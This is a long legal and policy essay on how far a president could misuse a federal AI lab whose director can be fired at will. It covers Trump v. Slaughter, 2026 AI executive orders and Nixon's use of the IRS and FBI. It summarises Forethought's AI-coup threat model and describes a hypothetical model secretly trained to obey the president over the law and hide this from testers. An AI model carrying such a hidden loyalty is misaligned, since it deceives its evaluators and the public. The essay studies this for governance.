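# Limits on a President's Use of a Federal AI Lab When Its Leaders Can Be Fired at Will

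## What a federal AI lab would put in a president's hands

A federal AI lab would be owned or run by the US government and would develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. No such lab exists. The leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are private companies, though the government became much more involved with them during 2026 and some commentators now want it to take them over.

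A federal AI lab would answer to the president. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that Congress generally cannot stop a president from firing the head of an agency that exercises executive power. A president could therefore probably fire the lab's director for refusing an order, including one to use the lab against a political rival. Protection against such an order would instead have to come from courts, Congress, auditors, prosecutors, the lab's own staff, or the design of the AI system.

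### How close the United States has come

So far Washington has mostly sought access to developers' models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, developers may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. An earlier draft had a 90-day window. Trump dropped it in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to object, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026).

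Ten days after the signing, the government also used compulsion. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, called the licence requirement unprecedented because the department had long held that remote use of software is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued.

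In August the large developers agreed to a review framework under the June order. The administration was still keeping the text private in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) collects reports suggesting that a submitted model sits in a high-security environment with detailed logs of access, and that the company's employees may have only limited use of it during the review. On September 29 the White House had issued another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and announced an accord with industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president presented the accord as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

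Public ownership has advanced less. The government already holds shares in chipmakers, including 9.9% of Intel. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving it 5% of the company, a stake that The Decoder valued at more than $40 billion. The talks were at a "conceptual" stage, the plan might need an act of Congress, and no deal had become public by December. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would put 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund, according to Tom's Hardware. A 5% stake would not give the government control of OpenAI, but it would create a conflict of interest. As Axios noted in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), officials who decide whether to hold back an OpenAI model would be deciding about the government's own investment.

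A government can control an AI lab in several ways that fall between owning shares and seizing it outright. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, describes them as an escalation. The government first demands visibility through reports and evaluations, then requires its permission for some training runs and releases. The next stage is operational integration, which includes classified development, secure facilities for selected models and government direction of computing capacity. Formal nationalization is the last resort, after a crisis or when the milder forms have failed. The essay judges the United States "not close to formal nationalization" and expects the labs to stay in private hands while working more and more like defence contractors. That forecast seems right about ownership, but a company deep in operational integration could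 become a federal AI lab without changing owners if officials came to direct what its systems do each day.

A private company can decline government work, as Anthropic did in early 2026 when it held out against the Defense Department over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A lab under the president's command would have no such standing to refuse, so that protection would be lost. Advocates of nationalization reply that private owners don't answer to voters. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) argues that public models could follow democratic values, whereas private ones follow profit. Whether they would depends a good deal on the limits on the president's control over the lab.

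### Why it would differ from an ordinary agency

Presidents have long found the bureaucracy hard to control. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein uses the story in his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) to argue that the real limit on presidential control has been practical. An order passes through many people, and any of them can stall it, misread it, refuse it or tell a reporter.

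AI reduces the number of people in that chain. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a Pentagon video-analysis system that lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. If, for illustration, each person on an improper job had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 86% with 2,000 people and about 2% with 20. Real employees influence one another, and a president can pick the most loyal, so neither figure is a forecast, but it is hard to dispute that having fewer people makes exposure less likely.

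*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes the checks a president escapes when AI systems replace civil servants. Civil servants have some legal protection when they refuse to break the law, may face prosecution under a later president if they comply, and have consciences. An AI system has none of these reasons to hesitate unless someone designs it to refuse unlawful orders. It also will not leak, because its makers will design it to keep government secrets. The public learned about the torture at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed because people talked. If an AI system finishes a job in an afternoon, a judge has no time to stop it, and if it acts online, its victim may never learn that the government was responsible.

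The gravest version of this worry is a seizure of power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, identifies three risk factors:

1. Singular loyalty. An institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey one leader. Even dictators have needed soldiers and clerks who might desert them, and this leader would not.
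2. Secret loyalty. Someone trains a system to serve one person or group while it appears to serve the law. If that system helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, so a few compromised models could end up as a whole workforce.
3. Exclusive access. A handful of people keep the strongest capabilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking to themselves. They can use these to gain power directly, or to install the loyalties above without detection.

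A federal lab could bring all three risk factors within reach of one office. Forethought also sees danger outside government, and considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties. It says each risk factor depends on AI systems much more advanced than those of April 2025.

Rozenshtein argues that even existing tools, or ones a few years off, are enough to concentrate power in the presidency within current constitutional doctrine. He describes five routes. First, AI-driven attacks create a standing state of emergency, in which courts tend to defer to the president. Second, automated detection lets the government enforce every law against everyone, whereas limited staff once forced officials to choose which cases to pursue. Third, mass-produced, personalised messages let the government flood public debate, and the First Amendment does not restrict the government's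 own speech. Fourth, national security agencies use classified AI systems that nobody can fully explain, a combination of secrecy and opacity that the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box". Fifth, a model trained on the president's speeches and orders could help the president control the executive branch by checking every memo in every agency against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects the president has never considered.

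Jason DiNapoli, an army lawyer, expects the larger effect to come from a model inside the Oval Office that draws information up to the president. His paper *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026) points out that several of the present restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. This applies to a federal lab as well. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches do bind the president, and Congress can attach conditions to funding.

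A serious counterargument is that democracy requires a responsive bureaucracy, and AI would finally supply one. The president and vice president are the only officials whom the whole nation elects, a point the Supreme Court stressed in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). Voters who choose a president to change farm policy gain nothing when an unelected official stalls the change. Rozenshtein describes this argument but rejects it, because he thinks friction and professional independence help keep a country free. Yet he and his co-authors also grant, in the later article, that helping a president carry out an agenda has significant benefits.

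The reply assumes that elections make presidents accountable. This makes it a strong argument about policy but a weak one about the abuses that matter here. A president who orders the government to target challengers, or to use its resources for one party's campaign, damages the election that the argument relies on. It is therefore important to distinguish such orders from policy.

### Personal and partisan ends

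An order serves a personal end when it is meant to benefit the president as an individual, through money, revenge, protection from investigation or a longer hold on office. It serves a partisan end when it is meant to help a party win or keep power. Policy sets what the government will do for or to the public, on general grounds that do not depend on whom people support.

One of Rozenshtein's examples is a system that finds every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and starts proceedings against all of them. This is policy, even if many people would find it cruel, because it applies to the president's supporters and critics alike. Using the same system only against employees of firms that gave money to the other party would be partisan. As a rough test, an order is personal or partisan if swapping the names or parties in it would defeat its purpose.

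Whether an order counts as policy depends on what it requires people to do and the basis for choosing its targets. Hope of political gain cannot be the test, because every president hopes that good policy will win votes. Whether the order is legal is a separate question. A president who builds a road with money that Congress set aside for a hospital may be breaking the law but is still making policy.

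### Four test cases

The cases below are invented. They differ in how visible the harm is and in how many people must cooperate.

The search of the president's opponents begins when the White House chief of staff calls the lab's director with a list of sixty people: senators, donors, two journalists and a former prosecutor. The lab must search their tax returns, their communications, and the location and spending records that data brokers sell, and report anything a prosecutor could charge. The director gives the job to one engineer. Thousands of criminal statutes are in force, so a thorough enough search of almost anyone's life is likely to turn up something. The people on the list suffer first, whether or not they have done anything wrong, and others who see what happened to them may decide to keep quiet.

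In a harder variant, an aide sends no names and instead asks the system to propose ten thousand neutral-sounding audit rules and estimate whom each would catch. The aide picks one that covers nonprofits with recent changes of address, late filings and a high share of out-of-state donations. Suppose it selects 500 organisations, of which 450 oppose the president, even though the field has equal numbers of opponents and supporters. The tax officials who receive the rule see an ordinary measure against fraud. The evidence of its purpose is in the aide's exchange with the system, and that survives only if the lab keeps a usage log, which records who instructed the system, what they asked and what it did.

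The party campaign begins eight weeks before a congressional election, when the president's political director asks the lab's communications team to write messages to voters in thirty close districts. Each message would use government data to tailor its appeal to one recipient and urge a vote for the president's party. Rival candidates would lose a fair contest, voters would lose control of what they told the government in confidence, and taxpayers would pay for the campaign. Explaining a new benefit to the people entitled to it is ordinary government work, so an evasive order would describe the campaign as public information.

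The hidden loyalty starts with an order to the head of training to make the next model put the president's personal wishes above the law and the lab's own rules, and conceal this from testers. A few engineers could carry out the order, or an AI system that already does much of the training work. This is the simplest form of what Forethought calls a secret loyalty. When the order is given, there is no victim who could complain. The harm comes later, when agencies rely on the model, and it could reach anyone who depends on those agencies.

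Trading on the lab's forecasts for private gain would require only one analyst. If the lab forecasts crop yields, court rulings and the winners of large contracts, a presidential aide could ask to see the results two days before the responsible agencies do, and a relative of the president could trade on them. The investors on the other side of each trade would each lose a little and have no way of knowing why. A profit on shares the Treasury owned would be different, since that money would belong to the public.

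### Three questions for every check

A right to sue doesn't help people who don't know they have been wronged. The sixty people in the opponents search may learn of it when investigators arrive. In the cases of the private trade and the hidden loyalty, probably nobody outside the lab will find out unless a staff member talks or an auditor reads the logs.

The person who discovers an abuse may have no power to stop it, and the person who does may owe their job to the president. The time available to stop it also differs between the cases. A judge could halt an eight-week campaign halfway through, but an hour-long search would be over before a lawyer had drafted the complaint.

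If the president ignores a check, some rules carry a penalty, cut off money, or leave the lab technically unable to proceed, while others rely on goodwill. Executive Order 14409 requires confidentiality and limits on use for the models that developers hand over, but under a standard closing clause it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A company whose model officials misused therefore could not sue on the order itself.

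## What the Constitution lets Congress require of officials the president can fire

A president can revoke an executive order at any time, but an act of Congress is harder to undo. A statute that created a federal AI lab could place firm duties on its director. For ninety years Congress had good reason to think it could also stop a president from firing a director who carried out those duties, but it lost that option on June 29, 2026.

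### The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Federal law let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told the two that their service did not fit the administration's priorities. The Supreme Court had unanimously upheld the same clause in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), but in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) six justices struck it down and overruled the older case.

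Chief Justice John Roberts began from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one person, the president, who cannot do all of that work alone and so acts through officials. He then relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster whom Woodrow Wilson had fired without the Senate consent that a statute required. *Myers* gave the president "general administrative control" of those who carry out the laws. Roberts concluded that control requires the freedom to fire at will, because an official whom the president could not fire might use the president's power against the president's wishes.

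The majority also relied on the First Congress, which in 1789 worded the bill for a Department of Foreign Affairs on the assumption that the president could remove its head. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the House had debated only whether the Senate must agree to a firing, and had not decided whether Congress could limit the reasons for one. Twelve days before the ruling, the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Removal Power* (2026) had reviewed the same debates and warned that they might not yield a clear answer. The majority's rule is now law even though the history remains contested.

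The ruling applies to officials who exercise executive power, a term whose outer bounds Roberts declined to define. The trade commission was an easy case because it makes binding rules, judges disputes itself and sues in federal court. A lab that only trained models and published research would do none of these. Roberts noted that Congress has chartered bodies with no executive power, such as the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, and that it may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Congress could therefore try to place a research lab, or at least a testing body, under its own control.

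Such a lab could do little for the rest of the government. If it searched tax returns for prosecutors, it would be carrying out the law "against private parties", which the majority treats as executive power without exception. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) already bars Congress from giving executive work to an official whom Congress can remove. The opening might still matter for the hidden loyalty, because the people who train a model can plant one without dealing with the public.

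*Slaughter* also left open whether Congress can protect judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court from being fired at will, and whether it can protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. A lab's head of training might be an inferior officer. The Court let Congress protect some inferior officers in 1886 and 1988, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the new ruling may call into question those precedents and the job protections of ordinary civil servants. Even if the precedents survive, the president can replace the lab's director with someone willing to move the head of training to another job.

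Congress might give a lab director removal protection and hope that the courts would make another exception. If the Court instead found the clause unconstitutional, it would probably strike only that clause and leave the rest of the statute in force, as it usually does. The president would then have the lab without the protection that had persuaded Congress to create it. To avoid this, Congress could provide that the lab's most dangerous powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection.

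Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about a similar problem on a larger scale. Congress gave independent agencies broad powers to make rules and judge cases, perhaps because it believed that presidents would not control them, but presidents now do. Gorsuch wrote that a business that has displeased the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not also a new rule from another and a case before the in-house judges of a third. An AI lab that could search all the agencies' records at once would make such a campaign much easier to coordinate.

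Gorsuch also observed that Congress can hand over a power by simple majority but would probably need two-thirds of both houses to take it back, because the president would probably veto the bill. The best time to limit a federal AI lab is therefore when Congress writes the statute that creates it. Gorsuch would have courts review delegations more strictly, but he was mainly concerned with laws that govern private conduct. Stricter review of those laws would not stop a president from misusing a system that the government already owned.

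### Why the Federal Reserve exception probably stops short of an AI lab

The same day, the Court made one exception, by five votes to four. In August 2025, Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts wrote that this protection is constitutional, that courts can review whether a president has shown cause, and that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. She stayed in office while the case continued.

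The exception for the Federal Reserve rests on historical precedent. In 1791 the First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States, whose directors answered to private stockholders. Congress chartered the Second Bank in 1816 and let the president choose only five of its 25 directors. Roberts placed the Federal Reserve in this tradition because all three institutions reflect a belief that politicians should not manipulate the currency.

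The resemblance is loose because, as Brookings pointed out, the early banks were not central banks in the modern sense. Just Security traced the method to *United States v. Rahimi*, a 2024 gun case in which the Court compared modern restrictions with old ones by asking whether they shared a principle. A lawyer for an AI lab could similarly argue that the founders shielded one institution because political control would have destroyed public trust in it, and that people might distrust a politically controlled AI system for the same reason. Sotomayor asked in *Slaughter* why the principle should be limited to money.

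That argument would probably fail, because Roberts stated only the narrow principle that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) infers that the Court may want a precedent from the founding era before it allows another exception. An AI lab has no obvious founding-era precedent. The early republic's closest equivalent to a government technology lab was perhaps its armouries, which answered to the War Department.

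Three of the five justices in the *Cook* majority had dissented in *Slaughter*, so a new exception would also need the votes of both Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had just joined in abolishing the general protection. Congress could copy the Second Bank more closely, with mostly private shareholders and only a few directors chosen by the president, but the government would not then control the company, so the lab would hardly be a federal one.

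### The case for letting the president fire the director

The majority's best argument is that voters know whom to punish when one president is in charge. Alexander Hamilton warned that putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because each can blame another. An independent agency is also still subject to politics, because it tends to come under the influence of the members of Congress who oversee it. Roberts supported this point by citing an article that Kagan had written as a professor.

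The argument is stronger for an AI lab than for a trade regulator. A director with a ten-year term and protection from firing would control some of the most powerful technology in the world without having been elected. The director might withhold a system from the army, favour one company over another, or personally plant the hidden loyalty, since Forethought considered the leaders of AI projects its most likely source.

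A statute with removal protection would still let a president fire a director suspected of tampering with a model, but the president would need evidence of malfeasance, and perhaps a hearing. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook was still in office ten months after Trump tried to remove her. That delay protected the central bank from an accusation that no court had tested. At an AI lab, the same delay would leave the suspected director in charge of the model during the litigation.

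Sotomayor replied that the Constitution also values stability and impartial administration. She quoted Joseph Story, an early nineteenth-century justice and scholar, who feared that an unlimited power to fire would turn officials into "the mere tools and creatures of the president". Elections are also a weak check on secret orders. Voters cannot punish a president for a search of sixty opponents if they never hear about it, and a second-term president cannot run again.

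On balance, there is a good case for letting an elected president remove a lab director quickly. That case does much less to justify privately telling the director what to do with the lab. A president can have the power to remove the director without the power to give private instructions, though many people treat the two as one.

### Firing, directing and taking over

Andrew Jackson's quarrel with the Second Bank shows the difference between directing an official and acting in the official's place. A statute left it to the Treasury secretary to decide whether to move the government's deposits out of the Bank. In 1833 Jackson tried to direct the secretary, William Duane, to move them. Duane refused, so Jackson fired him and appointed Roger Taney, who gave the order. Had Jackson signed the order himself, he would have been acting in the secretary's place.

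The Senate censured Jackson the next year and refused to confirm Taney. Jackson still got his way, but in public and at some cost.

*Slaughter* settles only the president's power to fire officials. In practice, that power also gives a president much of the power to direct them, because presidents enforce their control by removing officials or threatening to, as the Congressional Research Service observes. An official who wants to keep the job may obey an instruction that has no legal force. The legal difference between the two powers still matters when an official refuses, because it determines whether the refusal breaks the law and whether the instructed act is valid without that official's agreement.

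The law on a president acting in an official's place is older and less favourable to presidents. In 1823 Attorney General William Wirt advised James Monroe that when a statute gives a duty to a named officer, the president's job is to see that the officer performs it, and that a president who performed it personally would break the law. Federal law lets presidents delegate their own statutory functions to subordinates, but no general statute lets them take over functions that Congress gave to someone else.

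At an AI lab, someone might need only a login to take over an official's duty. Suppose the statute requires the director's approval for any search of personal records, and a White House aide enters the sixty names into the system without asking the director. In Wirt's view, the search is unlawful even if the president could have ordered the director to approve it.

### Whether the president can direct

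The constitutional argument for a power to direct has three premises:

1. All federal executive power belongs to the president.
2. An official who carries out a statute is using the president's power and has none of their own.
3. Whoever owns a power may decide how a deputy uses it.

If all three hold, Congress cannot give a lab director the final say on anything that involves executive power, even if the statute assigns the decision to the director by name.

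Opponents mostly attack the middle premise. They argue that an official's authority comes from the statute, because Congress creates offices and assigns their duties. Their main precedent is *Kendall v. United States* (1838). Congress had ordered the postmaster general, Amos Kendall, to credit some mail contractors with whatever sum a Treasury official found they were owed. Kendall credited most of it and withheld about $39,000. His lawyers argued that he answered only to the president. The Court ordered him to credit the rest, and held that the president's duty to see the laws carried out does not include a power to forbid their execution.

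*Kendall* is a limited precedent because the postmaster general only had to enter a fixed sum in the books, with no judgement to exercise, while many of a lab director's decisions would involve a good deal of judgement. But there is also early evidence about an official who did exercise judgement. Sotomayor cited an 1808 letter in which President Thomas Jefferson wrote that he had "no right to interfere in the least" with the decisions of the comptroller of the Treasury.

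Even in *Myers*, the source of "general administrative control", Chief Justice William Howard Taft left open whether the president could overrule an officer on a duty that Congress had specifically committed to that officer's discretion. The president could still fire the officer afterwards.

Two law professors developed the modern arguments in this dispute. In "Presidential Administration" (2001), Kagan argued that when a statute gives a decision to a cabinet secretary and does not mention the president, Congress probably meant the president to be able to direct it, since everyone knows that secretaries work for the president. Kagan concluded that courts should assume this unless the statute clearly says otherwise. She excluded the independent commissions, because Congress had shown, by protecting their members from removal, that it wanted them kept at a distance from the president.

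Peter Strauss took the opposite view in "Overseer, or 'The Decider'?" (2007). The Constitution lets a president demand written opinions from the heads of departments, which would be odd to spell out if the president could simply make their decisions. In Strauss's view, the president is an overseer who may consult officials, argue with them and ultimately fire them, but not make their decisions. He thought that officials who believe the law requires obedience will consider only the president's wishes, instead of weighing them against the statute as they would if they believed the decision was legally theirs.

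*Slaughter* strengthens the argument for presidential direction. Roberts wrote that officers "exercise the President's power, not their own", which is almost exactly the argument's second premise. The decision also removes Kagan's reason for excluding independent commissions from her presumption, so it would now cover them too. She would have let Congress opt out by saying so clearly, but that is now in doubt as well, because Congress cannot give away a power that belongs to the president.

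Strauss's side still has one good argument. If presidents could give legally binding orders, an official who disobeyed would be neglecting a duty, and the old statute already allowed removal for neglect. The majority's insistence on firing at will makes more sense if firing is how a president prevails over an official who has a legal right to refuse. Someone who thinks presidents can give binding orders can answer that they need both that power and the power to fire at will, and that proving neglect in court takes too long.

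The present Court would probably let a president direct a choice that a statute leaves open, but would be much less likely to let a president order an official to break the statute. *Slaughter* left *Kendall* in place, citing it only in a footnote about judges in the District of Columbia, and Roberts's reasoning relies on the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out.

The outcome would therefore depend heavily on the wording of the lab's statute. If it says the director "may approve searches in the public interest", Strauss would leave the decision on the sixty names to the director, while under Kagan's presumption it would belong to the president. If the statute bans anyone from searching a person's records because of their political views, an order to do so is unlawful on either theory.

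### Civilian research and military work

The strength of such a ban also depends on what the lab does. The usual framework comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Jackson wrote that a president's authority is strongest when Congress has given permission, uncertain when Congress has not spoken, and weakest when the president defies a statute. A president who defies a statute wins only if the Constitution gives the president a power over the matter that Congress cannot limit.

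Sotomayor pointed out that Jackson's one example of that weakest position was *Humphrey's Executor*. *Slaughter* has now overruled that case, but the framework survives. Roberts cited *Youngstown* as proof that the president "is not all powerful".

Under the framework, Congress has the stronger position when a lab does civilian research. The Constitution gives the president no separate power over medical models or weather forecasts, so a president who ignored a limit Congress set on their use could rely on little except general control of the executive branch.

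A lab that plans military operations or analyses foreign intelligence is different, because the president is commander-in-chief and conducts foreign relations. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court let a president disregard a statute about how passports should describe Jerusalem, because the power to recognise foreign governments belongs to the president alone. Government lawyers would make a similar claim of exclusive presidential power over a military AI system.

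Congress also has military powers, including the power to make rules for the armed forces. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Congress had authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The president's instructions extended this to ships coming from those ports, and the Court held a captain who had followed the instructions liable for damages. A ban on using military AI to search the records of domestic political opponents would therefore have a good chance of surviving a constitutional challenge, but a requirement that the lab's director approve each use of a model in battle probably would not.

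This gives a president a reason to move the lab into the Defense Department or to call a search of opponents counterintelligence. Congress can make either tactic less useful by banning specific acts, such as searching a named citizen's messages for political reasons, no matter which department houses the lab or what officials call the work.

### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service lists several options that appear to remain open to Congress after *Slaughter*. Congress can take back powers it has delegated, abolish an agency, or divide it and give the parts to others. It could divide an AI lab so that one agency trains the model, another holds the personal data and a third runs the computers. The president could fire the heads of all three, but an improper order would have to pass through three sets of staff. AI reduces the number of people an order must pass through,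 and dividing the lab would partly reverse that.

Congress can also require the Senate's consent for more jobs. Agency heads already need it, and Congress can extend the requirement to inferior officers such as the head of training. Congress can also prescribe procedures. The research service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must carry out their work, such as the requirement to consult the public before making a regulation. It also mentions quorums and supermajority votes for agencies led by several people. A duty to record every use of the system, or to give written reasons for a search, resembles these ordinary rules more than removal protection.

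"Congress's Anti-Removal Power" (2023), by the law professors Aaron Nielson and Christopher Walker, argues that even where Congress may not forbid a firing, the Constitution leaves it ways to discourage one. The most important is the Senate's power to confirm the successor. If the president fires the director of an AI lab, the Senate can hold hearings on the dismissal and delay or reject the nominee to replace the director. If Congress also restricts who may run the lab in the meantime, the president has to weigh the benefit of firing a stubborn director against months with an acting director the president did not choose.

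Acting officials weaken Senate confirmation as a check on the president. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, a president can often fill a vacant post for 210 days or longer with a Senate-confirmed official from elsewhere in the government or a senior employee of the agency. Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies when the president created the vacancy by firing someone. A statute for an AI lab could settle the matter by making a designated career deputy the only permitted acting director, although the president might claim a constitutional right to fire the deputy too. A Senate controlled by the president's own party also may not want to make it hard to replace a fired official.

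Even a hostile Senate would help less against the search of sixty opponents than against training a model with a hidden loyalty. The president would need a cooperative director for only an afternoon to carry out the search, but possibly for months to train the model and test that its loyalty stays hidden.

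## How Nixon's White House used the IRS, FBI and CIA, and what stopped it

Richard Nixon, president from 1969 to 1974, could fire the heads of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the FBI and the CIA at will. His aides asked all three agencies to work against his opponents. Congress later obtained memos, testimony and recordings that show who went along and who refused, so this is the best-documented test of what a president can do with capable agencies whose leaders have no protection from being fired.

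Two congressional inquiries supply most of the evidence. The House Judiciary Committee's *Impeachment of Richard M. Nixon, President of the United States* (1974) argues for removing Nixon, and the second of its three charges is that he misused federal agencies. *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) is the report of the Church Committee, a Senate committee led by Frank Church that had the agencies' own files and also examined earlier presidents.

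### The IRS files on activists

In early 1969 a White House aide, Tom Charles Huston, recommended that the IRS examine left-wing tax-exempt organisations. Nixon reportedly agreed, and on June 16 his adviser Arthur Burns told the IRS commissioner, Randolph Thrower, that the president was concerned. On June 25 a Senate subcommittee berated an IRS official, Leon Green, saying the agency had done too little about activist groups. That day Green proposed a new unit, which became the Special Service Staff. The Church Committee found no evidence that the White House had ordered or specifically suggested the unit. IRS officials seem to have worked out for themselves what would satisfy their critics.

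Green intended the unit only to gather information and refer possible tax violations to field offices. But it took most of its names from the FBI and the Justice Department, which had not chosen them for tax reasons. One FBI list contained 2,300 organisations labelled "Old Left", "New Left" or "Right Wing". A Justice Department printout of at least 10,000 names also included prominent citizens who might help to calm a riot. The unit's staff didn't know this and opened files on them too. By 1973 the unit had targeted about 8,000 people and 3,000 groups, including the Ford Foundation and about fifty branches of the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation.

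Its head, Paul Wright, came to see the work as part of a fight against extremists. Green noticed, but relied on the field offices to reject weak cases, and they rarely did. When the Detroit office declined to pursue some campus activists, Wright complained that this was one of the "very few" refusals. An auditor in San Francisco examined a civil liberties library even though he thought the unit hadn't given him a good enough reason. Another officer investigated a woman because she had the same name as an activist's wife.

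The unit checked about 5,000 taxpayers and referred only 225 cases. These brought in a little over $600,000, of which $501,000 came from four cases. Donald Alexander, who became commissioner in 1973, closed the unit when he learned of it.

The IRS had behaved similarly under John F. Kennedy. When a reporter asked Kennedy in November 1961 about the funding of right-wing extremists, he said he was sure the tax authorities examined such things. The next day an IRS official asked for a list of organisations to check, and an agency lawyer supplied 18, taken partly from *Newsweek* and *Time*. Neither programme began with a presidential order that anyone could have refused.

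### Johnnie Walters and the list of 575 names

Requests about named people met more resistance, though not at first. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, told a White House aide that the president wanted a report on a tax investigation of George Wallace, a likely rival of Nixon's in 1972. Thrower gave the aide the report in March 1970, and parts of it appeared in a newspaper column shortly before Wallace's primary for governor of Alabama. Thrower then warned Haldeman and another senior aide, John Ehrlichman, that leaking tax information was a crime.

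Thrower left in 1971. Nixon said on tape that May that he wanted a ruthless successor who would do as he was told, show the president any return he asked for, and go after enemies and not friends. He appointed Johnnie Walters, a tax lawyer from the Justice Department.

In the summer of 1972 Ehrlichman pressed Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who was Walters's superior, to have the IRS interview the Democratic Party's chairman, Lawrence O'Brien. The agency normally left such interviews until after an election, but it gave in and interviewed O'Brien in August. When Walters reported that there was nothing more to do, Ehrlichman complained of his "foot dragging tactics". Walters told Shultz that he would give up his job any time Shultz wanted it.

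On September 11 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave Walters a list of 575 people who worked for or had donated to George McGovern, Nixon's Democratic opponent. He wanted the IRS to investigate them in a way that would "not cause ripples". Walters replied that doing so would be disastrous for the IRS and the administration, and would make Watergate look like a "Sunday School picnic". Two days later he and Shultz agreed to do nothing. Dean told Nixon about the problem on September 15, and Nixon offered to straighten out Shultz or the IRS if necessary. Dean tried again on September 25, asking about only 50 to 70 of the names, and again Walters and Shultz did nothing.

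The Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation's *Investigation into certain charges of use of Internal Revenue Service* (1973) followed a six-month inquiry. Feinsilber's *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure* reported that the committee found no evidence of harassing audits against the people on the list. The committee also found that Walters had not told the Justice Department about the White House's requests, although the requests apparently broke the law. Walters's refusal of the requests protected 575 people but left Dean free to try elsewhere. In March 1973 Dean told Nixon that he no longer needed Walters because he had "a couple of sources" inside the IRS.

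Walters had based his argument on the likely consequences, not on a statute. Nixon could have fired both him and Shultz, but losing a Treasury secretary eight weeks before an election would have attracted attention, which may be why he waited. Walters left on April 30, 1973. Haldeman and Ehrlichman resigned over Watergate the same day, so the White House was in a poor position to exploit the vacancy. Nixon's third commissioner, Alexander, closed the Special Service Staff.

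### J. Edgar Hoover and the Huston Plan

The FBI was more cooperative. From May 1969 it tapped the telephones of at least 17 government employees and journalists on Nixon's authority, supposedly to find the source of leaks. Alexander Haig, then a White House aide, told the bureau to keep the taps out of its normal index. One target, Morton Halperin, left the National Security Council staff that September and later advised Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions. The FBI kept tapping Halperin's phone until February 1971 and sent Haldeman summaries that covered Muskie's political activities. According to the House Judiciary Committee, the taps did not show that any of the 17 had leaked anything.

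Justice Department policy called for a review of every tap after ninety days, but nobody reviewed these. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended them when he was about to testify to a House subcommittee. William Ruckelshaus, who later ran the bureau for a time, said Hoover habitually stopped taps before such hearings so he could report a low number.

In June 1970 Nixon asked the heads of the FBI, the CIA and two other intelligence agencies to study domestic unrest. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide, turned their report into a plan for burglary, mail opening and more electronic surveillance of Americans. In his memo, Huston admitted that burglary was "clearly illegal" but called it the most fruitful technique. Nixon approved the plan in July, but the White House withdrew the order about two weeks later, after FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover and Attorney General John Mitchell objected.

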